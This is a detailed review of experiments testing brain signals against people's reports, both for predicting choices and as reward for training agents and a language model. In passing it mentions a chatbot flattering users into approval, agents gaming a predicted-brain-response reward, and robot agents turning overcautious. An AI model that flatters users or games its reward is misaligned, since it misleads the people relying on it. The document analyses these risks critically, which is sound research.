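Economists and marketing researchers have come closest to testing brain data fairly against what people say or do. They studied what people would pay for, eat, watch or fund, so they could often check their predictions against real outcomes. Brain data gave better predictions in some of these comparisons, but only of what a crowd would do. Only one study below also compared how well brain data and ratings predicted the choices of the people in the scanner, and the ratings were far more accurate.

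### Using a weak decoder to make honesty pay

Suppose the residents of a building are deciding whether to hire a security guard, who would benefit everyone, including residents who don't pay. If each resident's share of the cost depends on how much they say they value the guard, they have a reason to understate that value. When enough residents do this, the building goes without a guard who would have been worth the money. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

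An ideal set of rules would do four things: buy the good exactly when its total benefit exceeds its cost, make honesty everyone's best strategy, raise the whole cost from the group, and leave nobody expecting to lose by taking part. Economists had proved that no rules based only on people's reports can do all four. Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, got round the proof by adding a second source of information. Ten volunteers played 50 rounds each in an fMRI scanner, and each round went as follows:

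1. The volunteer saw how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, either a low amount ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). They would receive this amount if the group bought the good.
2. The scanner recorded their brain activity while they looked at the amount. A decoder later used this recording to estimate whether the value was low or high.
3. The volunteer learned the size of the group, from 5 to 25 people, and the cost, which was $5 per member.
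4. The volunteer reported a low or a high value, and was free to lie.
5. The group bought the good only if the reported values added up to more than the cost. Each volunteer's tax depended on both their report and the decoder's estimate, and was higher if the two disagreed.

The researchers had assigned the values themselves, so they knew exactly who was lying.

A simplified version of the tax shows why the decoder can be weak. Say the decoder is right with probability q, and a volunteer pays a fine F whenever their report and its estimate disagree. An honest volunteer pays the fine with probability 1 − q, and a liar pays it with probability q. On average, then, lying costs an extra

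qF − (1 − q)F = (2q − 1)F

If lying saves $1 in tax and the decoder is right 60% of the time, any fine above $5 makes honesty cheaper than lying. At 55% accuracy the fine has to be above $10, and at 50% no fine is large enough. The group can split the fines equally among its members so that honest members don't lose money on average, although some will still pay unfair fines. Under the actual rules, honesty was the best strategy for everyone once accuracy passed 55%, and everyone could expect to gain by taking part once it passed 60%.

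Krajbich and colleagues told the volunteers that the decoder had been 60% accurate in an earlier test. In this experiment it was only 56% accurate, with a standard error of 4 points, so it may have done no better than chance. Yet the volunteers told the truth in 99.5% of the rounds when their value was high and 96.5% when it was low. The groups obtained 93% of the greatest possible benefit. The researchers calculated that the best rules using reports alone would have obtained 23%, but nobody played by those rules.

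The volunteers got no feedback during the experiment, so their honesty depended on how accurate they thought the decoder was. When asked afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 64% on average. A fake scanner might have worked just as well, as long as no one discovered it was fake.

In this experiment, people's reports were still the alignment signal, and the decoder was used to keep them honest. Honest reports identified people's values about 98% of the time, far more often than the decoder did. This is a promising way to use a poor decoder, but it helps only when people misreport deliberately, not when they don't know their own values. The volunteers knew theirs because they had just read them off a screen.

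The decoder's errors also mustn't be biased in one direction. Suppose a company fines raters whenever their ratings disagree with a decoder that mostly detects pleasure. A rater who enjoys the chatbot's praise but notices that the repayments are wrong would honestly click thumbs-down, and the decoder would probably output "satisfied". If the decoder is right only 40% of the time about people who have just been flattered, lying reduces their expected fine by 0.2F, where F is the fine for each disagreement.

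Krajbich and colleagues point out that any informative signal would work, perhaps even pupil width. In a Caltech press release, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote on it. That would be much harder than the experiment, because researchers can't assign people a value for a highway and would need another source of accurate labels for the decoder.

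### Predicting choices from people who were not choosing

Choices with real consequences can provide such labels. When people answer hypothetical questions, they tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) tested whether a decoder trained on real choices could predict what people would choose before they were offered a choice.

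Researchers put hungry volunteers in an fMRI scanner and showed them pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. The volunteers knew they would have to eat three spoonfuls of one of the snacks, but not that they would get to choose. Afterwards, outside the scanner, they had to pick one snack from each of 50 pairs, and might have to eat one of their picks. For each of 17 volunteers, the researchers fitted a decoder to 48 of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the other two, repeating this until they had predicted every pair.

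According to the 2013 working paper, the predictions were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were significantly better than guessing for nine of the 17 volunteers. The success rate among those nine was 68%, but this is slightly inflated because the researchers selected them for how well the predictions worked. More impressively, when the decoder rated a snack 10 percentage points more likely to be chosen by these volunteers, they chose it about 8 points more often.

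An early mistake by Smith and colleagues shows how easily a decoder can appear to work. Their first ten volunteers chose from 200 pairs drawn from the same 100 snacks, so most snacks appeared in both the data used to fit the decoder and the data used to test it. The decoder was right well over 80% of the time, which the researchers found suspiciously high. They realised that if a brain is divided into 45,000 small cubes, a few will by chance have responded to only one snack, such as a chocolate bar. If a volunteer kept choosing that bar, the decoder could learn to associate activity in that cube with the chosen snack. It would then correctly predict the choice of that bar in new pairs without having detected anything about its value. For the 17 later volunteers, each snack appeared in only one pair, which removed the problem.

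This study can't show that brain data is better than choices, because it used the volunteers' choices as the standard for judging the brain data. It could have tested whether brain data is better than ratings, since the volunteers also rated every snack from −3 to 3, but Smith and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

They also found that predictions got worse when they used only the two brain regions best known for valuation. They suggest that other regions helped because attention and arousal also rise with value. Hayden and Niv would expect this. Relying on attention and arousal does no harm when predicting snack choices, but an alarming headline also raises both, so a decoder that relied on them might score the headline as valuable.

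### Forecasting what a crowd will do

The best-known successes for brain data come from neuroforecasting, in which researchers scan a small group of people and use their average brain response to predict what a much larger population will do.

Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, showed smokers television advertisements from three campaigns while recording their brain activity with fMRI. All the advertisements urged viewers to call the same quit-smoking helpline. There were 31 smokers, according to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*. They smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, and Falk and colleagues selected people who scored above 9 out of 10 on a measure of their intention to quit.

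The smokers also predicted which campaigns would work best. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*, they found Campaign C annoying and expected it to fail. Industry experts disliked it too. But Campaign C produced the strongest response in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead that earlier studies had linked to successful persuasion. Campaign C then did better than the other two. Calls to the helpline rose after all three campaigns, to between 2.8 and 32 times their level in a month without advertising.

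The smokers' ratings failed here, but they were amateur forecasts of how other people would react to advertising rather than reports of what the smokers wanted. Someone who correctly reports that an advertisement annoys them can still misjudge whether it will get strangers to call.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) compared brain data with people's own choices. They scanned 30 volunteers who were deciding whether to give money to 36 documentary films then raising funds on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each volunteer had $5, and the researchers carried out one of their decisions, picked at random. After the scan, the volunteers rated how much they liked each film, how likely it was to reach its funding target and how it made them feel. A few weeks later, half the films had reached their targets.

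Forecasts based on the volunteers' choices and ratings were right 52.9% of the time, which is about chance. Forecasts based on activity in a few brain regions were right 59.1% of the time. Nearly all the useful information came from the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes active when people anticipate something good. When the researchers repeated the study with 32 other volunteers and 36 other projects, forecasts from choices and ratings were right 55.8% of the time and forecasts from brain activity 61.1%.

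The same volunteers also provide the most direct comparison for individual people. Genevsky and colleagues tried to predict which films each volunteer had decided to fund, and the result was the reverse of the Kickstarter forecasts:

| What the researchers predicted | Ratings (with choices, for Kickstarter) | Brain regions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer's own funding decisions | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
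| Success on Kickstarter, first study | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Success on Kickstarter, second study | 55.8% | 61.1% | 59.3% |

The volunteers gave their ratings after deciding, and people may talk themselves into liking what they have just chosen, so 86.4% probably overstates how well the ratings predict choices. But the gap is almost 29 points, and adding brain data to the ratings didn't improve the predictions. Scanning these particular people would not have helped a developer predict what they would do.

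### Why a crowd is different from a person

It seems odd that a brain signal could be bad at predicting the choices of the person it came from and still forecast what thousands of strangers will do. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain this by splitting the value that a person places on an option into two parts:

U = V(shared) + V(own)

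V(shared) is the part most people have in common, such as quick interest in a striking picture. V(own) is specific to the person, such as a fondness for films about their home town. A person's choice depends on both. Researchers need only V(shared) to forecast a crowd's choices, because the personal parts mostly cancel out in a large population. They don't cancel out in a group of 30 people, especially if nearly all of them are in their early twenties. If activity in the accumbens mainly reflects V(shared), it will predict the crowd's choices well but one person's choice poorly.

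To test this, Genevsky and colleagues took brain data from an earlier experiment on crowdfunding for films and an experiment with online videos. They then asked 2,956 new people online about the same films and 992 about the same videos. A model using brain data explained 25% of the variation in the films' popularity with the online panel and 22% for the videos. The scanned volunteers' choices explained 10% for the films and less than 1% for the videos.

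The researchers also divided each panel into quarters according to how closely people matched the scanned volunteers in age, education, employment and other respects. For the films, the volunteers' choices explained 19% of the variation in the most similar quarter, and the brain data explained 21%. In the least similar quarter, the choices explained 8% and the brain data 23%. A company could therefore have got much of the scanner's advantage for films by recruiting a more representative group. This would not have worked for the videos, because the volunteers' choices were almost useless even in the most similar quarter.

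An earlier EEG study, *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing* (Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues, 2014), measured how similar viewers' brain responses were while they watched television programmes that had already been broadcast. The more similar the responses, the more interest the programme had attracted from the public. Here too, the measure predicted the wider audience's ratings more accurately than it predicted the participants' own.

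If a brain signal forecasts strangers' behaviour better than the volunteers' choices do, it contains information that the choices don't, but it isn't necessarily closer to what the volunteers value. On the explanation that Genevsky and colleagues give, the signal forecasts better because it leaves out part of what the volunteers value. The chatbot user's promise to a sister never to borrow money again belongs to V(own), so a signal that leaves out V(own) would leave out the promise.

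A developer who trains one model for everybody might be satisfied with measuring V(shared), but these studies test whether brain signals predict popularity. A brain signal that correctly forecast how many people would click thumbs-up on the flattering version of GPT-4o would count as a success in neuroforecasting. The smoking study comes closer to what alignment needs, because its participants wanted to quit and calling a helpline is a step towards quitting. However, the calls came from other smokers, not the participants.

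### How solid are the forecasts?

Neuroforecasting studies scan few people and, more seriously, forecast few things. Falk and colleagues had only three campaigns, so a random ranking would be entirely correct one time in six. How often and where each advertisement ran could also have affected the number of calls. A follow-up, *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success* (2015), scanned 50 smokers and used a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that the researchers had located in advance with a separate task, which gave them less freedom to pick whichever region happened to fit.

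With 36 films, an accuracy of 59.1% is about 21 correct forecasts, compared with 19 for the choices and ratings. Tossing a coin for each film would get at least 21 right about one time in five. Genevsky and colleagues report a much smaller probability of 0.008, presumably because they counted each volunteer's response to a film as a separate observation. When they compared whole films, the link between accumbens activity and funding had a p-value of 0.029, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

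A simpler forecast, based only on the type of picture used to advertise each film, would have done better on the same films. Of those advertised with a picture of a face, 83% reached their targets, compared with 50% of those with a picture of text and 17% of those with a picture of a place. A rule that predicts success for faces and failure for places, and guesses at random for text, would be right about 72% of the time. That rule was drawn from the same results it predicts, and the accumbens result held up when the researchers controlled for the type of picture. But the rule's accuracy suggests that a fair test should compare brain data with simple facts about the options as well as with what people say.

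The 2017 study also chose its measurements in a way that favoured the brain data. The researchers looked for moments when activity in a region differed between films that later succeeded and films that later failed, then used activity at those moments to forecast success. This makes the forecast look better than it would be on new films. The 2025 analysis is more convincing here because it used the same four-second window for every region, and activity in the accumbens still forecast the internet panels' preferences. However, it reused old scans, so it is not an independent replication. The panels were also a poor stand-in for the real markets, since their preferences had a correlation of only 0.12 with success on Kickstarter and 0.24 with real viewing of the videos. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that differences in the people, the tasks and the timing may explain this.

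Researchers also disagree about which brain region to measure. In the smoking studies, the useful signal came from the medial prefrontal cortex. In the crowdfunding studies, it came from the accumbens, while medial prefrontal activity helped to predict the volunteers' own choices but not funding outcomes. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the accumbens may matter most when an option is simply attractive, and the prefrontal region when people have to weigh good against bad or think about themselves. In 2025 they added that forecasting purchases people make to avoid harm, such as insurance, may require yet another region. They may be right, but if the region can differ for each kind of market, almost any result could fit the theory. Researchers could test it by naming the region before they collect the data.

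EEG studies have the same difficulty. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (2026) tested whether the brain responses of people watching entrepreneurs' pitches could forecast how much money the entrepreneurs would raise. The similarity between viewers' brain signals, the kind of measure that had worked for Dmochowski and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.13 with the money raised, which was not significant. The left–right difference in a rhythm at the front of the head had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. The reported p-values imply that there were only about 14 pitches, too few to be confident that 0.66 is better than 0.46. With so few pitches, researchers who try several brain measures will often find one that beats the viewers' predictions by luck.

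### A warning before a relapse

None of the forecasting studies tests whether a brain signal can reveal something about a person before that person reports it. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023) comes closer. Alagapan and colleagues treated ten people whose severe depression had not improved with other treatments. Surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain, and the device could also record activity there. After 24 weeks, nine of the ten had improved substantially and seven were in remission.

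Six patients provided usable recordings. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish recordings made early in treatment, when the patients were ill, from recordings made late in treatment, when they were well. The decoder could then follow each patient's recovery over the weeks in between. In one patient who recovered and then relapsed, the signal moved back towards the "ill" pattern about a month before the relapse showed in the clinical assessments.

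This is the right kind of comparison for alignment because it uses the same person's later condition as an independent standard. If the result generalizes, a recording could reveal a change that neither the patient nor the doctor has noticed. But we can't estimate from one relapse how often the signal would shift without a relapse following, and a doctor would need to know that before acting on the signal.

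A decoder trained on these labels could also learn to detect time instead of mood, because other things change between the first weeks after brain surgery and the last, including the tissue around the electrodes. Alagapan and colleagues answer that the signal responded when doctors adjusted the treatment, and that changes in the patients' facial expressions on video matched their recovery. Both points support a real link with depression. But doctors judge depression largely from what patients tell them, so the decoder is still being tested against self-report. It also estimates how ill someone is, which is much simpler than what they want.

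An equivalent test for a chatbot would be to use brain data to predict which ratings people take back a month later, after they have seen the correct facts. Brain data would be the better signal only if it predicted this more accurately than how sure people said they were when they gave the ratings.

### What each study can show

| Study | People and method | Compared with | Outside criterion | Result | What it can show |
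|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajbich and colleagues | 10, fMRI | Reports, with the decoder as a check | Values the researchers assigned | Decoder 56% accurate; reports about 98% honest | People who believe in a weak decoder will report honestly |
| Smith and colleagues | 17, fMRI | Chance only | The same person's later choices | 61.3% accurate | Brain activity predicts some choices before people know they will choose |
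| Falk and colleagues | 31, fMRI | Smokers' predictions | Calls to a helpline | Strongest response to the best campaign, which smokers expected to fail | Possible extra information about a crowd, from three campaigns |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017, individuals | 30, fMRI | Ratings | The same person's choices | Brain 57.8%, ratings 86.4% | Ratings predict a person's own choices far better |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017, crowd | 30 and 32, fMRI | Choices and ratings | Success on Kickstarter | Brain 59.1% and 61.1%; choices and ratings 52.9% and 55.8% | A small amount of extra information about a crowd |
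| Genevsky and colleagues, 2025 | 32 and 33, earlier fMRI scans | Choices | Preferences of internet panels | Brain explained 25% and 22% of the variation; choices 10% and under 1% | The brain signal depends less on who is in the sample |
| *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* | Viewers of about 14 pitches, EEG | Viewers' predictions | Money raised | Correlation of 0.66 for one brain measure, 0.13 for another; viewers 0.46 | Little, until someone repeats it with more pitches |
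| Alagapan and colleagues | 6 patients, implanted electrodes | Clinical assessments | The same patient's later relapse | Signal changed about a month earlier in one patient | A brain signal might give early warning of a change in a person's condition |

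## Experiments that train artificial agents on decoded brain signals

The studies above used brain signals to predict what people would do, but aligning AI with these signals also requires using them to train it. For more than a decade, researchers have tried this on a small scale with agents, which are programs that play a game, control a simulated robot arm or act in some other environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each one, and learns to favour actions with higher rewards. In most of the experiments below, part of the reward comes from brain recordings of people watching or driving.

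Agents usually learned faster with feedback decoded from brain signals than with hardly any feedback. But someone watching an agent could also press a button when it goes wrong, and only three of the studies below compared the brain signal with ratings or labels that people gave deliberately. The brain signal did clearly better only once, in very simple games.

### How a perceived mistake becomes a reward

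The error-related potential is the EEG response to a perceived mistake, a dip in scalp voltage that recovers within about half a second. People produce it involuntarily, without instructions. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) add in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* that it follows mistakes people hear or feel as well as those they see. Many other brain responses are tied to one kind of event, such as a grammatical slip. Because the error potential is more general, a decoder of it might work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

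The response only marks a mistake that the person noticed, and it doesn't show what the agent should have done instead.

The brain's response to seeing an error is small, usually a few millionths of a volt, and background brain activity is often larger. Averaging 100 recordings cuts random background activity to a tenth, which makes the response clear. But an agent needs feedback on the move it has just made, so the decoder has to work from a single recording of a second or two. It outputs p, the estimated probability that the person saw an error.

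Developers then turn p into part of the reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

The task reward comes from the environment, for example when a robot arm lifts the right object, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α at 0.3, an action loses 0.12 points if the decoder gives it a 90% probability of being an error, and gains 0.09 if that probability is 20%. If the decoder output favors neither answer, p is 0.5 and the brain signal adds nothing.

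### When most alarms are false

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are errors, and the decoder is right 75% of the time, both when the person saw an error and when they didn't. Out of 1,000 actions:

| | Decoder flags an error | Decoder flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 errors | 75 | 25 |
| 900 correct actions | 225 | 675 |

Of the 300 actions the decoder flags, only 75 (25%) are real errors. Because 10% of all actions are errors, a decoder that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time but useless. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how common errors were.

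How much the false alarms matter depends on how developers use the flags. A robot that undid every flagged action would undo three good ones for each bad one. False alarms are less of a problem in training, which depends on average rewards. If each flag subtracts one point, the agent loses an average of 0.75 points for an error and 0.25 for a correct action. This half-point difference stays the same however rare errors are, and an agent can detect it by trying the same action many times. For the same reason, Krajbich and colleagues' fines could make honesty the more profitable choice even with a weak decoder.

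Suppose nine people watch the same action, and the majority of their decoded reactions decides whether to flag it as an error. If the decoder's mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time, and about 68% of flagged actions are real errors. A single button press from someone who is right 95% of the time does just as well. At this level of accuracy, a decoded reaction would have to cost less than a ninth as much as a button press to be the cheaper option. That is possible, since people react without extra effort, but somebody has to fit the cap and calibrate the decoder first.

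Averaging also removes only random mistakes. If a fast but correct movement startles everyone who sees it, the decoder will keep flagging it as an error and the agent will learn to avoid it. Averaging is harder with a chatbot, which rarely writes the same sentence twice. Its developers would have to decide which sentences are similar enough to pool reactions to them. Similar wording isn't enough, because "Your repayments add up" can be true of one business plan and false of another.

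Flags also become less reliable as the agent improves. Once 2% of its actions are errors, the same decoder would raise 260 flags per 1,000 actions, and 15 of them (under 6%) would mark actual errors.

### Steering a cursor without meaning to

Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues reported one of the best-known early experiments in 2015. Twelve volunteers watched a device move step by step towards a target. The volunteers knew where the target was, but its location was not given to the device. The device's only reward was the volunteers' error responses, decoded from their brain activity. The device was first a cursor, then a simulated robot arm and finally a real one. In each case it learned within minutes to move towards the target.

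In that study the volunteers' job was to evaluate the device. In a 2016 experiment by Thorsten Zander, whose views on alignment came up earlier, and his colleagues, 19 volunteers influenced a cursor without realising it. They watched the cursor jump around a grid with a target in one corner. The researchers first trained a decoder on the volunteers' reactions to random jumps. Then, without telling the volunteers, they used the decoded reactions to make the cursor more likely to move in some directions and less likely to move in others. The cursor reached the target in about half as many jumps as a randomly moving one.

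This is good evidence that a passive brain-computer interface can guide a system without any deliberate signal from the user. But it was a very inefficient way to communicate, because the volunteers knew which corner they had in mind and could have selected it with one click.

The volunteers didn't know that their reactions were being used, so they had no reason to fake them. But they also couldn't correct the system if it misread them, or tell it to ignore a reaction they would have disowned.

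### The games in which brain signals beat manual labels

Xu and colleagues noticed a circularity in earlier experiments. To train an error decoder, researchers need recordings labeled as errors or non-errors, so they have to know which actions are right. Earlier teams had trained the decoder on much the same task that the agent was supposed to learn, so they could have rewarded the agent for the right actions directly, without using brain signals.

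Five volunteers watched a program play three simple games: moving a cursor along a line, catching a falling egg and finding a way through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The program made a move every 1.5 seconds. A decoder trained on their brain signals from one game could detect errors in another without retraining.

Xu and colleagues also avoided keeping someone in an electrode cap throughout the agent's training. Beforehand, they showed the volunteers sample games, decoded their reactions, and fitted a reward function that allowed for errors in the decoded labels. This function does the same job as a chatbot's reward model. The agent then trained on it and the game's own reward. It learned 2.25 times as fast, and the method needed about 76% fewer human reactions.

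This study also has the comparison most favourable to brain signals. Xu and colleagues report that error potentials gave more accurate labels than manual labelling, with less delay, and that people found them more comfortable. This is plausible for these games, because pressing a key every 1.5 seconds is tiring and a slightly late press may be counted against the next move. But the right move in a small maze is obvious at a glance, so the volunteers could react correctly as fast as the agent moved. Judging a business plan takes minutes, and one click at the end adds little effort. The advantage over manual labels would probably shrink as judgements became slower and less frequent, and many of the judgements that matter most for alignment are slow and infrequent.

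### Robot arms and replayed reactions

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) tried a harder task in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down at a goal without hitting other objects. Some agents received a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions. Others received a dense reward, which also rewarded them for staying close to a precomputed ideal path. A third group received signals for success and collisions plus decoded error potentials. In the last third of training, agents succeeded 0% of the time with the sparse reward, 54% with the dense reward and 39% with brain feedback.

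These figures are weak evidence that brain feedback can replace much of the work of writing a reward by hand, because nobody watched these agents train. Kim and colleagues instead replayed EEG from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. They don't explain how they matched the recordings to the simulated arm's actions. If a computer checked each action and replayed an error recording whenever the action was bad, the arm was learning from the computer's check, with some noise added by the decoder. If the recordings played in order, they were unrelated to what the arm did, and something else must explain the improvement.

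The first explanation seems more likely. In that case, the experiment measures how much decoder noise a learning agent can tolerate, and the results are encouraging. Most decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate, and agents improved even with some of the weaker ones. The experiment can't show that human reactions contain preferences that programmers would leave out. Kim and colleagues hoped that the arm would learn, for example, how much clearance people like around obstacles, but they judged its movements against a path they had defined themselves.

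The November 2025 follow-up used the same recordings with a similar task and varied the weight α. Agents succeeded 22% of the time without brain feedback, 37% with α at 0.3, and 14% with α at 0.5. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The weights aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study calculated the brain reward as 1 − p and the follow-up calculated it as 0.5 − p. Some of the differences between conditions may also be chance, because success varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points.

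Agents with α at 0.5 had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues suggest that heavy brain feedback made them too cautious. An agent can avoid startling people by attempting very little, so developers need a measure of success other than brain signals to decide how heavily to weight those signals.

Neither robot study had a condition in which people pressed a button. People couldn't press one during replayed recordings, but the researchers could have simulated a person who pressed it correctly 95% of the time.

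### Surprise behind the wheel

A more recent driving study, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, does include a comparison with ratings. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had people in a virtual-reality driving simulator follow a car that braked without warning, and analysed EEG from 20 drivers. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car braked, the EEG showed a positive peak called the P3, which tends to follow surprising events and to grow with mental effort. The peak was larger when the drivers had to brake themselves than when a computer braked for them.

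A driver can be surprised when nobody has made a mistake, so the P3 is not an error-related potential. Zhuang and colleagues assume that a good driver would have avoided a scene that provokes a strong response. They divided the recordings into strong and weak responses and trained a neural network to predict from images of the road which response a scene would produce. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. During training, the self-driving agent lost up to one point for scenes likely to produce a strong response. It also lost 100 points for each collision and a small amount for standing still, and was rewarded for keeping a suitable distance.

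No one had to wear electrodes while the agent trained, which makes the method far more practical. But the agent was optimising against a network's prediction of a brain response, and a later section discusses the risk this creates.

For comparison, three people watched pairs of two-second clips and chose the better driving in each, 2,000 pairs in all. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it in the same way as the predicted brain response. They trained each kind of agent five times and scored it out of 100 for how far it got and how few collisions it had:

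| Source of feedback | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Human driving, used to give the agent a start | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| People's choices between clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-based agent had the best average in both scenarios. But if the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, its 13-point lead over the choice-based agent in the braking scenario has a standard error of about 22, and its 8-point lead in the left-turn scenario has a standard error of about 13. Differences of this size would often arise by chance between two equally good methods. The results do suggest that both kinds of human feedback helped in the braking scenario, where the simulator's reward alone produced very poor driving.

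Using brain data appears to have saved Zhuang and colleagues little human time, if any. They describe ratings as time-consuming, and their raters spent about ten hours on the task. But in the braking scenario, each of the 20 drivers completed four sessions of about six minutes, or about eight hours in total, not counting the time spent fitting caps. The researchers also recruited 12 other people whose data they couldn't use, because the headset made them sick or they didn't engage with the task.

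The simplest alternative to EEG was the drivers' braking, which the simulator recorded. The researchers could have trained a network to predict hard braking from the road images and penalised scenes that scored highly, since a driver who has to brake hard has probably been surprised. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the EEG added any information beyond the braking data.

### Can a decoder tell when an agent is failing?

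EEG picks up brief responses to single events. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a signal that lasts as long as an agent is doing badly. They used fNIRS, which is slower than EEG but tolerates movement better. They tested whether a decoder could provide the feedback needed to train an agent, but they didn't train one.

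The researchers recruited 25 people, who wore a sensor on the forehead while a robot arm placed a cube, a spacecraft landed or a bird flew between pipes. In some sessions people only watched, and in others they controlled the agent. The agents they watched were scripted to begin each attempt by playing well, but might switch at some point to playing badly until the end of the attempt. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, gives the chance of such a switch as about 30%.

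The labels came from the agent's actual performance, so bias in people's ratings could not affect the decoder. But Santaniello and colleagues didn't ask the viewers to rate the agent's play as it happened, so we don't know whether the decoder could detect failures that viewers missed, or only those they would have reported if asked. The labels also leave out the viewer's preferences. A crash landing would still be labeled "worst-case" for a viewer who found it more entertaining than a smooth one.

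The researchers scored the decoders with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged moments that are real failures) and recall (the share of failures that the decoder flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, precision was 0.25 and recall was 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.375. Santaniello and colleagues used equal numbers of good and bad moments, so guessing would give 0.50. This balance makes the task easier than it would be if errors were rare.

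Decoders trained on other recordings from the same people had F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.72 across the six combinations of task and role. The paper reports a higher score, 0.79, for decoders fitted to one person alone. Scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54 on people who were not in the training data, about what guessing would achieve. Calibrating the decoders with a fifth of the new person's recordings raised scores to between 0.52 and 0.57. The paper describes this as an average improvement of 17%, but the calibrated decoders were still only slightly better than guessing.

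Even the higher scores may be inflated. The decoder worked on windows of 5 to 7 seconds, with a new window starting every 1 or 2 seconds. Two 6-second windows that start a second apart share five seconds of data and usually the same label. The researchers used 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing and validation. If they assigned windows at random, about 84% of the test windows would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A decoder could then score well by recognising a stretch of recording it had already seen, much as Smith and colleagues' first decoder recognised snacks.

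Santaniello and colleagues don't say whether they kept neighbouring windows together, so we can't tell whether information leaked between the training and test data. Decoders that estimated how far an agent's action was from a good one explained about 80% of the variation for people in the training data, but about 1% for new people in the one case where the paper gives a figure. A leak could produce that gap, but so could real differences between people's brains. The result for new people is more trustworthy because this kind of leak can't affect it, and it gives no sign of a usable signal without calibration.

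The sessions in which people controlled the agent have a further problem, because someone playing badly moves more and tries harder than someone watching bad play, and the decoder may have detected that. The players' keypresses also showed what they wanted the agent to do. Some volunteers said that watching the spacecraft and the bird was boring, and an alignment signal that depends on people's reactions won't work if they stop paying attention.

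### Teaching a language model from readers' EEG

The agents described so far moved cursors, arms and cars. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) is closer to the chatbot case because it used EEG to tune a language model, GPT-2-large. Harada and Oseki aimed to make the model write more positive reviews, using EEG from a public dataset in which 12 people read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews.

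First they arranged the sentences in pairs, each with a positive sentence and a neutral or negative one, and marked the positive one as preferred. They then trained a decoder, built on a larger language model, to pick the preferred sentence from its text together with the EEG recorded as people read each word. Finally, they trained GPT-2-large on the decoder's choices. The accuracy of the decoder depended on what it received:

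- text alone: 79.3%
- text and EEG: 82.9%
- text and random noise in place of EEG: 75.4%

With a second version of the larger model, the figures were 79.1% for text alone, 81.6% with EEG and 77.4% with noise. Adding EEG therefore helped by 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The comparison with noise overstates the gain, because noise made the decoder worse than text alone. Giving the decoder real EEG from the wrong sentences would have been more informative. If that had helped too, the gain would have come from general features of EEG and not from the reader's reaction to the sentence.

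Harada and Oseki didn't test a decoder that received only EEG. The text alone accounts for most of the accuracy, so calling the output decoded human feedback overstates the EEG's role. The output is mainly a language model's prediction from the text, with a small correction from the EEG.

The EEG also did not show what the readers preferred. The labels were the sentiment of the sentences, which the readers had been asked to identify. If a reader preferred a witty negative review to a dull positive one, the positive one would still have been recorded as their preference. The tests of the finished model had the same limitation, because other language models judged which of its reviews were more positive.

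The comparison with human feedback used 506 pairs made from 47 of the sentences, which people had rated on a five-point scale. Harada and Oseki trained three versions of GPT-2-large, one on the ratings for those pairs, one on the decoder's choices with EEG, and one on the choices from text alone. All three worked about equally well, though the version with EEG may have been slightly ahead. For this task, then, two much easier methods did about as well as the brain recordings. One person could rate 47 sentences in a few minutes, and the text-only version needed neither ratings of those pairs nor electrodes at that stage.

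With more training pairs, the model's continuations became more positive, whatever the prompt. Given the opening of a review that complained about a 77-minute film, the model turned the complaint into praise, as the researchers had trained it to do. But the untrained model would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to watch the film.

### An attempt to teach moral reasoning with brain scans

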